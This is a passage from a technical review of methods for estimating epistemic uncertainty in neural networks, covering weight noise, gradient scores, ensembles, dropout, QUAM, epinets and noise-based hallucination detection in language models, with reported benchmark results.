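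The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images in five of their tests. The entropy row uses the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities.

| Method | Digits / clothing | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | House numbers / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / house numbers | CIFAR-100 / scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.980 | 0.889 | 0.896 | 0.534 | 0.423 |
| Equal weight noise | 0.980 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.510 | 0.394 |
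| ExGrad | 0.981 | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.800 | 0.769 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| REGrad with all three changes | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.791 |
| GradNorm | 0.227 | 0.107 | 0.245 | 0.107 | 0.275 |

Weight noise and entropy have almost the same AUROC in every column, even where both are close to or below chance. The logistic model predicts this if sensitivity mostly repeats the network's confidence.

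The best evidence for gradients comes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, entropy was barely better than chance, while the full REGrad method had an AUROC of 0.881. But REGrad reached 0.867 with the last layer alone, where the score is again a product of feature size and a function of the probabilities, so most of the advantage over entropy doesn't require gradients. For the network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the earlier layers helped. Using weighted layers instead of the last layer alone raised REGrad's AUROC from 0.882 to 0.907, but entropy reached 0.896.

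GradNorm's results look very poor, but Wang and Ji seem to have counted large values as unfamiliar, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues intended. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, reversing the ranking turns GradNorm's AUROC of 0.107 into 0.893, slightly better than Wang and Ji's own method. But on vision transformers, a different type of network, they found that GradNorm's AUROC was between 0.530 and 0.728 without any reversal. The sign can therefore change from one network to another even with the same formula. Anyone using such a score would need examples of unfamiliar inputs to check its direction, but a method for detecting unknown inputs is supposed to work without them.

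Wang and Ji also tested how well the scores identify wrong answers on ordinary test images. They measured how quickly accuracy rises as one discards the least certain predictions, on a scale where higher is better. Averaged over four datasets, the full method scored 0.904, ExGrad 0.897 and weight noise 0.863. Entropy, which uses only the network's own confidence, scored 0.902, so the gradients added almost nothing for predicting errors.

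Another of their tests is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because it measures whether more data on high-scoring inputs would help. They trained small networks on a few labelled images, then repeatedly added the highest-scoring images and retrained. Average accuracy over ten rounds and four datasets was 48.8 per cent for the full method, 47.5 for weight noise, 47.1 for ExGrad and 46.0 for entropy. This supports their claim that the score contains more than aleatoric uncertainty. But most of the gain over ExGrad came from handwritten digits, where results varied by several percentage points between runs, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was less than 0.1 points. They did not test choosing images at random for comparison.

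The full method also lacks the speed that made the shortcut attractive. It took 76 seconds to score 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 43 seconds for weight noise with 100 copies and 3 seconds for entropy. Wang and Ji chose λ and the input noise strength based on performance across their experimental tasks, which may favour their method a little, though nearby values gave similar results.

### CUPID

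In *CUPID*, Xu and Fan (2026) adopt Wang and Ji's claims about the posterior and about vanishing gradients, but they insert a small trainable module into a network with fixed weights rather than measuring gradients with respect to those weights. During training, the module learns to change the features at one layer as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same. For a new input, the epistemic score is how far the prediction moves when the changed features replace the original ones. To first order, this is the network's sensitivity to those features multiplied by the change the module makes.

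The module was inserted into a network that detects glaucoma from eye photographs. The epistemic score detected unfamiliar images from two other collections of eye photographs with AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.978, compared with 0.733 and 0.869 for Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 0.898 and dropout reached 0.887.

The module's epistemic score had mixed results at predicting errors. On the original glaucoma data, its AUROC was 0.769, about the same as dropout's 0.768 and lower than a Bayesian network's 0.829. The module's separate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty did best, at 0.870. On photographs of skin lesions, the epistemic score did best, at 0.855, compared with 0.829 for dropout.

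These results provide little support for gradient size, because the module learns from training examples which changes to the features are harmless, and a bare gradient doesn't have that information about the data. Xu and Fan try to connect the two by proving that some change to the weights has the same effect on the prediction as the module's change to the features. But they require the module to leave the prediction almost unchanged, so leaving the weights alone would have almost the same effect.

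## Independently trained networks and dropout against noise around one network

The methods so far all measure the effect of small changes to the weights or activations of one trained network. Deep ensembles instead compare several independently trained networks. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than Bayesian approximations. They suspected that the approximations explore the area around a single solution, while training from different starting points leads to different solutions.

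### Measuring how different two networks are

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent. They then sampled weights around a trained network in four ways:

- They moved the weights in random directions by various distances.
- They applied dropout at various rates.
- They drew each weight from its own Gaussian, with the mean and spread that the weight had in the last part of training.
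- They drew the weights from a Gaussian that varied only along the few main directions of movement in the last part of training.

The first is close to equal weight noise, because adding equal Gaussian noise to a million weights moves them a nearly fixed distance in a random direction. The last two resemble SWAG.

To compare two networks, they counted the fraction of images on which the predicted classes differ. A bad network will disagree with a good one just by making mistakes, so they compared disagreement at each level of accuracy and worked out two reference values. Suppose the original network has accuracy a*, the other has accuracy a, and there are C classes. If the second network is just the first with some of its answers changed at random, the disagreement is

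(C − 1)(a* − a) / (Ca* − 1)

If the two networks make unrelated mistakes, it is

(1 − a*)a + a*(1 − a) + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

With ten classes and an original accuracy of 90 per cent, a sample with 80 per cent accuracy would disagree on 11 per cent of images in the first case and 28 per cent in the second. A sample with 90 per cent accuracy would disagree on none in the first case and 19 per cent in the second.

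Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed with the original network far more than samples of the same accuracy from any of the four local methods did. The samples mostly disagreed more only as they became less accurate. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But even the independently trained networks disagreed less than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

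Distance in weight space was a poor measure of how much predictions differed. Some samples drawn around one network lay far from its original weights but still made similar predictions. Curved paths of low loss can also connect two independently trained networks, and the predictions change along these paths even though the loss barely does.

Fort and colleagues also measured disagreement on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the CIFAR-10 networks had not been trained on. They drew five samples with each method and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence among their predictions, which is zero when all five are identical. The divergence was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the Gaussian with a few main directions and 0.034 for the Gaussian with independent weights.

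These numbers measure how much the networks disagree, but a method with a small spread could still rank inputs perfectly. One result favours local samples. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the curve that best fitted the samples' accuracy and disagreement implied that when a tenth of the right answers change, about 60 per cent of the wrong ones do. This is an estimate from the curve, not a count of changed answers, and the network's own confidence might explain the difference, because an answer that scored only slightly above the alternatives is easier to change.

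### A second solution that local noise cannot find

A model with one weight shows what local noise can miss. Let the output be

f(x; w) = w²x₁ + wx₂

Suppose all 100 training points are at (1, 0), their labels average 1, and the label noise has variance 1. The output there is w², so w = 1 and w = −1 fit the data equally well. At (0, 1), the prediction is 1 with w = 1 and −1 with w = −1. With a flat prior, half of the posterior lies near each solution, so the standard deviation of the prediction at (0, 1) is about 1.

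A Laplace approximation around w = 1 has a curvature of 400, which gives w a standard deviation of 0.05. The output's standard deviation at (1, 0) is then 0.1, which is correct for the average of 100 measurements. But at (0, 1) it is 0.05, twenty times smaller than the correct value of about 1. With 10,000 training points at (1, 0), it would fall to 0.005, while the correct value would barely change. Even noise with exactly the right local shape therefore misses the second solution, because the curvature at w = 1 does not show that it exists.

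An ensemble can find both solutions, because training from a positive start ends at 1 and training from a negative start ends at −1. But if both signs are equally likely, all five networks in an ensemble end up at the same solution one time in sixteen.

### Searching for a network that disagrees

One can also look for the second solution deliberately. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, propose a method called QUAM, which takes a trained network and a test input and searches for other weights that fit the training data about as well but give a different prediction for that input. If the search succeeds, the training data do not settle the answer. The search solves

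maximise D( p(y | x, w), p(y | x, w + δ) ) over δ

subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w + δ | D) ≤ γ

Here D(·, ·) measures the distance between two predictions, and γ is the largest loss of fit that the search allows.

In practice, QUAM runs one search for each class, trying to make the network predict that class. The penalty for fitting the training data badly starts mild and becomes stricter during the search. This can let the weights cross a region of high loss and reach another solution, as a search from w = 1 to w = −1 would require. The uncertainty score averages how far each network encountered during the searches differs from the original prediction, with more weight on networks that fit the training data better.

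QUAM is closely related to the formula JΣJᵀ. If the loss is a perfect bowl with curvature H and D is the squared change in a single output, then the largest change that the constraint allows is

2γ · JH⁻¹Jᵀ

This is the Laplace variance multiplied by a constant. The two methods differ when the loss around the trained network isn't quadratic, or when there is another solution outside that region.

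Schweighofer and colleagues argue that ensembles also miss solutions. Gradient descent tends to learn the features that correlate most strongly with the labels, so networks trained from different starting weights often rely on the same ones. In the face photographs Madras and colleagues used for training, every man wore glasses. An ensemble of networks that had all learned to look for glasses would agree on the wrong answer for a man without them.

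They tested this on a two-dimensional toy problem, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. QUAM matched the reference most closely, and the other methods missed uncertainty in regions far from the class boundary. The table gives AUROCs for larger tests. The first four rows cover detecting unfamiliar or deliberately difficult images, and the last covers detecting mistakes on ordinary ones. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the training classes that ordinary classifiers assign to one of those classes with high confidence. ImageNet-A contains familiar objects that classifiers get wrong with high confidence.

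| Test | Network's own entropy | Laplace | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / clothing | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Digits / letters | 0.888 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet / ImageNet-O | 0.626 | – | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet / ImageNet-A | 0.792 | – | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| ImageNet mistakes | 0.867 | – | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

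On the digits, the Laplace approximation and dropout did worse than the network's own entropy, while the ensemble and QUAM did better, as one would expect if local samples miss solutions that matter. On ImageNet, however, the ensemble's disagreement indicated mistakes less reliably than the network's own entropy did.

The ImageNet results need a different explanation from the one with two separate solutions, because Schweighofer and colleagues changed only the last layer there to save computation. With the features fixed, the training loss is convex in that layer's weights, so all the low-loss settings form a single connected region and QUAM can't have found a second one. Its advantage probably comes from finding the few directions in that region that change the prediction for a particular image, which random noise on so many weights would rarely hit. Convexity may also explain why an ensemble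 of retrained last layers did so badly, with an AUROC of 0.562 on ImageNet-O, since training leads towards the same solution from every starting point. The ensemble in the table instead combined complete networks of different sizes.

### Dropout as an approximate posterior

People normally use dropout only during training, to reduce overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed that a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model built from layers of random functions. Leaving dropout on after training would then produce samples from an approximate posterior.

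The argument uses variational inference, which picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. This amounts to minimising

−E_q[ log p(D | w) ] + KL( q ‖ prior )

With dropout, a sample from q is the weight matrix with random columns set to zero, and training adjusts the matrix. The first term is the average training loss under dropout, which dropout training already minimises. The usual penalty on large weights serves as the second term. Training a network with dropout therefore fits an approximate posterior, even when that isn't the goal.

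Dropout's weak point is its family of distributions. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that duplicating every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so one cannot tell from it whether the training set held one copy of each example or a thousand. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but it exposes the problem that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

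In the two-weight regression, suppose dropout keeps each input with probability 0.9, there is no weight penalty, and the labels average 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training sets both weights to 1. The output at either input is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.09. This is true at both the input with 100 training points and the input with one, and it would still be true with a million of each. If the labels at (0, 1) averaged 3, the variance there would be 0.81, because dropout noise is proportional to the size of the weight. As with equal noise, the variance here depends on the shape of the trained function and not on how much evidence supports it.

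Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, includes a procedure for learning the dropout rate from the data. With more data, the first term of the objective counts for more and favours less dropout, so the spread can shrink. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it gets to the exact posterior. A single rate for a whole layer also can't give a well-measured weight less noise than a poorly measured one in the same layer.

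Dropout also disturbs a network much more than the noise in PEP does, so comparisons between the two are hard to interpret. Dropout could do better or worse because of the shape of its noise, the size of its noise, or because the network was trained to withstand it. A fair test would apply several kinds of small noise to one network, each at a strength that lowers accuracy on familiar data by the same amount.

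### Ensembles are not the truth either

A plain ensemble of independently trained networks also fails in the two-weight regression, even though it seems like the obvious standard for judging methods that need less compute. The loss has a single minimum once the prior is included, so training leads to the same weights from every starting point. The networks therefore make the same predictions everywhere, and the ensemble's variance at (0, 1) is zero instead of 0.5.

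Osband and colleagues have a remedy, which is to give each member different random noise on the labels and a different random draw from the prior. In the regression, a member trained this way on N labels for one weight gets

w = (sum of the N noisy labels + random draw) / (N + 1)

The label noise and the draw each have variance 1, so the variance of w across members is (N + 1)/(N + 1)² = 1/(N + 1). That is 1/101 for the first weight and 1/2 for the second, which matches the Bayesian answer exactly. For deep networks, the method adds the output of a fixed random network to each member and trains only the rest. Members agree where the data constrain them and can differ elsewhere. There is no proof that the result is correct for deep networks, though the method is correct in the simple case.

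Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, raise a more damaging objection, based on real networks. They split the uncertainty of an ensemble's average prediction into two parts:

U(average prediction) = variance across members + average U of the members

For a prediction with class probabilities p_c, U is 1 − Σ_c p_c², which is zero when one class has probability 1. The first part is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. If it carries information that a single network lacks, it should be higher on shifted data than on familiar data even when the members' individual predictions are equally uncertain on both.

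Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks. As others had found, the networks in an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when the comparison was limited to images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement was almost the same, with differences that were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. So the members' individual uncertainty already contained most of the information about the shift that their disagreement provided, just as the network's entropy already contained most of the information from weight noise in Wang and Ji's tests.

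An ensemble's average prediction has a lower Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, than its members do on average. The difference is exactly the variance across members, which is a measure of their disagreement. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had the same Brier score as a single wider network, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on shifted ones. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Disagreement therefore seems to show where a larger network would do better, which isn't the same as where more data would help.

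The shifted images came from new collections or had added blur and fog, but they still showed classes that the networks knew, so disagreement might be more informative about entirely new kinds of objects. Abe and colleagues also showed that exact Bayesian inference gives a higher variance on shifted data after the same adjustment, so the problem is ensembles as an approximation, not the idea of epistemic variance. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites their work as a caution against treating ensembles as the gold standard.

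*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) takes the opposite position, that ensembles are the only Bayesian neural networks that average over their posterior exactly. The argument relies on empirical Bayes, which fits the prior to the data. If the fitted prior puts all its probability on the solutions that training found, so does the posterior, and averaging over the members is exact. This description of an ensemble is coherent, but it doesn't make disagreement among the members a better measure of ignorance. In the two-weight regression, the fitted prior would allow only one weight setting, and the variance at (0, 1) would still be zero.

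Members also share their training data, their loss function and usually their architecture. If the labels contain a systematic error, all the members learn it and agree. Disagreement between them measures the effect of the random start, and adding members won't reveal that the training procedure was wrong. Mixing architectures removes one shared assumption, but when Abe and colleagues tried it, the mixed ensembles performed no better on shifted data than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar data.

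### Larger networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement can disappear as models grow, even without more data. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If individual predictions have variance v, the average of M of them has variance v/M, so averages over large groups hardly differ from one another. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. Although the networks themselves did not change, the disagreement between groups shrank as the groups grew, and its AUROC for detecting house numbers fell slightly.

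Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work like an ensemble internally, because it averages over many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell sharply as the networks got wider, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement still tended to be higher on clothing than on digits, and the AUROC for telling the two apart rose slightly. But an alarm threshold set on narrow networks would have missed unfamiliar images with wide ones. Kirsch also cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection of unfamiliar images got significantly worse in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

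In the experiment most relevant to weight perturbation, Kirsch recovered most of the lost disagreement from a single wide network. Kirsch trained ten masks, each of which keeps some rows and columns of the network's weight matrices and removes the rest, to differ as much as possible while keeping the loss on the digits low. The ten masked networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. Masking perturbs the weights, so perturbing one network can produce much of an ensemble's variety if the perturbations are chosen for that purpose. QUAM, for example, chooses them by searching.

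However, more disagreement did not improve detection. The entropy of the extracted networks' average prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original wide network. Kirsch also says that the experiment is consistent with internal averaging but doesn't prove that this averaging causes the collapse.

### Networks trained to represent their own uncertainty

An alternative is to train a network for this purpose from the start. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one:

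f(x, z) = base network(x) + epinet(features of x, z)

The extra input z is a list of random numbers. The base network runs once, the epinet runs with several values of z, and the variation in the output is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network, as in the ensembles with random priors, and the other part learns to cancel the variation where there are data.

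They judge the result with joint predictions, which test epistemic uncertainty more directly than unfamiliar images do. Suppose a network gives a drawing a probability of 0.5 of being a rabbit and 0.5 of being a duck, and two people then label it. If the drawing is ambiguous, each of the four pairs of labels should have a probability of 0.25. If the drawing is clear and the network hasn't learned what it shows, the two labels will match, so "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" should each have a probability of 0.5. The prediction for a single label is the same in both cases, so only the joint prediction distinguishes ignorance from ambiguity. When the labels do match, the joint prediction that gives every pair 0.25 has a log loss of 1.39, and the one that gives each matching pair 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69.

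On ImageNet, a network with an epinet had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using less computation than two networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's classification accuracy. The epinet does not correspond to any distribution over the base network's weights, so epistemic uncertainty can be estimated well without perturbing them.

### What each method costs

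The table compares the costs, with K for the number of noisy runs and M for the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Extra training | Storage | Work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | None | One network | K runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if training used dropout | One network | K runs |
| Deep ensemble | M − 1 more networks | M networks | M runs |
| QUAM | None | One network and the training data | One search per class |
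| Epinet | One small network | Less than two networks | One run, plus K runs of the epinet |

Ensembles commonly have five members, and according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, adding more brings diminishing returns. Five members still require five times the training of a single network, which is a serious obstacle for the large policies that now control robots. Weight noise avoids this extra training, but ten noisy copies take twice as long to run as an ensemble of five.

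QUAM does nearly all its computation when it makes a prediction. Schweighofer and colleagues report that training one more ensemble member took more computation than running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, with a search for each of the 1,000 classes. QUAM also beat dropout when both used the same amount of computation. But QUAM has to search again for every new input, while an ensemble is trained only once. This may be acceptable for a medical scan that a doctor will examine anyway, but not for a robot that has to choose its next movement within a fraction of a second.

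## Language models: weight noise and wrong answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is a policy because it chooses each token based on the text so far. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers call these wrong answers hallucinations, and several groups have tried to detect them by adding noise to the model.

### What repeated sampling leaves out

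The usual test is to ask a model the same question several times and see how much its answers vary. They vary because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

This variation mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and the replies alone don't show which kind caused it. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking a model to name a city in the UK. Because the question has many right answers, the replies would vary even after unlimited training. The year of an obscure treaty has only one right answer, but the replies will also vary if the trained model gives 1912 and 1921 similar probabilities.

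Sampling can also miss ignorance completely. Suppose that two weight settings fit the training data equally well, and that one always answers 1912 and the other always answers 1921. Samples from either setting all agree. The entropy version of the variance split shows what is missing:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each setting's prediction + epistemic part

The average prediction gives each year a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each setting's own entropy is zero, so all 0.69 is epistemic. If both settings had given each year a probability of 0.5, the total entropy would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero. Perturbing the model is meant to find the other setting, although small noise may not reach it, as in the earlier example w²x₁ + wx₂.

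### One perturbed model for each answer

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, combine noise with ordinary sampling:

1. Draw a list of random numbers between 0 and α.
2. Let the model write one answer at a temperature of 0.5. At every token, add the same list to the activations of the MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in roughly the top third of the layers.
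3. Repeat with a new list until there are ten answers, then compute the entropy of the final answers.

The noise therefore changes the activations, not the weights. Adding a constant to an activation has roughly the same effect as changing a bias, a weight that adds a constant to a unit. Because the list stays fixed for a whole answer, effectively one perturbed model generates all the answer's tokens. A computer can also run many such models in one batch, which would be harder if each had different weights.

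Liu and colleagues argue that bias noise and weight noise have similar effects. Adding the same number ε to all of a unit's weights shifts its total input by ε Σⱼ hⱼ, where the hⱼ are its inputs. This is equivalent to changing the bias if Σⱼ hⱼ is about the same for every question. But independent noise with variance σ² on each weight gives a shift with variance σ² Σⱼ hⱼ², which can differ a lot between questions. Bias noise gives every question the same shift at that unit, so only later processing can make one question more sensitive than another.

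They tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), CSQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). A question counted as a positive case if the most common of its ten answers was wrong. The table gives the AUROC for sampling alone, then for sampling with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
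| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise helps more when the model reasons in several steps, because uncertainty accumulates. The noise did not reduce accuracy in their case study, where Llama-2-7B answered 23.6 per cent of the GSM8K questions correctly without noise and 24.1 per cent with it.

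The evidence suggests that weight noise does more than make answers more random the way a higher temperature would. On GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 brought no further improvement, but adding noise at 0.8 did. Across questions, the entropy from noise alone, at a temperature of zero, had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from sampling alone. The researchers take this as a sign that the two carry different information. But part of the gap between 0.58 and 1 must come from chance, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy.

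Other changes helped as much as weight noise on some tasks. With Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt, without noise, raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.774 to 0.783, close to the 0.785 reached with noise. Shuffling raised the AUROC on CSQA to 0.721 but did not improve it on GSM8K. The choice of score can also matter more than the noise. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, a score based on token probabilities reached 0.793 without noise, well above the 0.751 for answer entropy with noise.

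Liu and colleagues did not compare the method with an ensemble of trained models. They tried dropout on 1 per cent of the outputs of the higher MLP blocks, but reported only that it lowered accuracy on CSQA from 70.1 to 67.5 per cent. They chose α separately for each model and dataset, using validation data. With one relative noise level for all three datasets, Llama-3.2-3B still improved on each, but its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.799 instead of 0.827.

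### Adding noise until performance changes

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (TFB; Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this tuning with a rule. TFB applies to models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction BA. B has few columns and A has few rows (eight in the experiments), so there are far fewer numbers to train than in W₀.

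TFB adds noise only in the directions that B can reach:

W = W₀ + BA + σUE

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of B, and the entries of E are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Multiplying B by ten and dividing A by ten changes neither the correction nor the noise, so TFB avoids the rescaling problem within each adapter. Adding noise of equal variance to every entry of A would not avoid it.

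To set σ, TFB labels 500 training examples with the model's own answers, then searches for the largest σ that changes the average loss by no more than 0.3 per cent. The rule therefore sets the noise by a permitted loss of performance, although an improvement of more than 0.3 per cent would also be too large.

Flatness enters the uncertainty estimate directly through this rule. Let H be the curvature of the average loss in the perturbed directions, and let ε be the permitted rise in loss. For small noise,

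expected rise in loss ≈ ½σ² tr(H), so σ² ≈ 2ε / tr(H)

A model with half the curvature gets twice the noise variance. For a squared-error loss and a network that fits its data closely, tr(H) is the average of ‖J‖² over the examples, which gives

output variance at x ≈ 2ε · ‖J(x)‖² / average of ‖J(xᵢ)‖²

The score is thus an input's sensitivity relative to that of a typical training example. This makes scores from different networks easier to compare, since multiplying every gradient by the same factor does not change the score. But as with PEP, σ is one number for the whole network, so it cannot change the ranking of inputs.

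Adding more noise to a flatter model makes sense if the model is flat because the data don't determine its weights, but less sense if the training method made it flat. Shi and colleagues also applied TFB to weights from BLoB, a method that trains with noise because it learns the mean and spread of the weights together. On all six of their datasets, TFB added more noise to these weights than to those of an ordinary adapter, by 38 per cent on average. Training with noise probably made the loss flatter. If two models were equally sensitive to weight noise on an unfamiliar question, the one with the flatter training loss would get the higher uncertainty score, whether or not it had learned less about that question.

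Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their rule is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference with a suitable ε. They leave open what ε should be, but the same mathematics gives an answer for ordinary variational inference. With N training examples, k independent noise values and a very wide prior, the best σ² is k / (N tr(H)), which corresponds to

ε = k / (2N)

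The permitted rise should therefore shrink as the training set grows, but TFB keeps it at 0.3 per cent. Winogrande-Small and Winogrande-Medium contain the same kind of question, with 640 and 2,258 examples respectively. If the curvature were equal, the Bayesian σ would fall by nearly half from the smaller dataset to the larger. TFB's σ fell only from 0.0045 to 0.0044.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The table gives the calibration error in per cent on three of the six datasets.

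| Method | ARC-Easy | Winogrande-Medium | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 7.00 | 13.83 | 9.77 |
| Ordinary adapter with TFB | 5.14 | 10.01 | 7.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.73 | 13.05 | 9.76 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 6.59 | 11.17 | 8.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 5.27 | 3.50 | 8.93 |
| BLoB | 2.70 | 4.28 | 2.91 |
| BLoB's mean weights with TFB | 2.44 | 3.83 | 2.67 |

TFB did slightly better than the small ensemble, and it didn't require training any more adapters. It also helped on less familiar material. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the ordinary adapter had a calibration error of 32.5 per cent on college chemistry questions, and TFB reduced this to 14.6 per cent.

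These are averages over many questions, and the experiments do not show whether the noisy copies disagree more on the questions the model gets wrong. The baselines also leave out temperature scaling, which matched or beat PEP's calibration on several image networks. Shi and colleagues show the spread at single inputs in a toy example, a small network fitted to 20 noisy points from y = x³ between −4 and 4. The spread grows outside that range, but this is weak evidence because equal noise also made the spread grow for larger inputs in the two-weight regression.

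### Scoring the tokens of a chain of reasoning

TokUR extends low-rank noise to long answers. It perturbs the query and key matrices in every attention layer, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the current one. The noise lies in the eight directions in which the original matrix has its largest effects, and the noise strength is fixed at 0.1. Neither choice uses the curvature of the loss, and the directions with the largest effects are not necessarily the ones that the data leave undetermined.

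The unperturbed model writes the answer. Two noisy copies then predict each token in the answer, with new noise for every token. TokUR splits the entropy of their average prediction into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, then sums each part over the answer. With two copies, the epistemic part for a token is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, the measure that Fort and colleagues used for independently trained networks.

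The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on GSM8K. Average entropy is the mean entropy of the unperturbed model's token predictions. Self-Certainty measures how far those predictions are from uniform, and DeepConf uses the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

| Score | Llama-3.2-1B: MATH500 | GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH500 | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B: MATH500 | GSM8K |
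|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.571 | 0.712 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.689 | 0.764 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.772 |
| DeepConf | 0.718 | 0.757 | 0.719 | 0.833 | 0.744 | 0.781 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.788 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.708 |

TokUR did much better than the other scores on MATH500, but disagreement between the noisy copies doesn't seem to be the reason. The epistemic part, which measures that disagreement, beat the aleatoric part in only one of the six columns, and by less than the variation between runs. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the noisy copies' predictions, which should be close to the unperturbed model's entropy if the noise is mild.

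Answer length may explain much of the gap between the aleatoric score and average entropy, because TokUR sums the per-token values and the baseline averages them. If two answers of 100 and 400 tokens both have an entropy of 0.1 per token, the baseline gives both 0.1, while TokUR gives them 10 and 40. A model may well write more when it fails to make progress on a hard problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested the noise more fairly in an experiment that corrected for length. They sampled many answers to each problem, kept the best-scoring tenth and took a majority vote. With 64 samples per problem on MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B got 60.9 per cent right using the epistemic score, compared with 59.4 using the aleatoric score and 59.7 using DeepConf. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 35.4, 33.6 and 33.3. The disagreement seems to add some information there, though the gain is small and sometimes disappeared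 on GSM8K.

The epistemic score failed on factual knowledge, where a measure of ignorance would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues tested it with FactScore, which breaks a long answer into single claims and checks each one. Of all Qwen2.5-3B's claims, 52.4 per cent were correct. In the half of its answers with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, only 45.3 per cent were correct, which is worse than choosing answers at random. Selecting the half with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty did help, raising the share of correct claims to 61.5 per cent.

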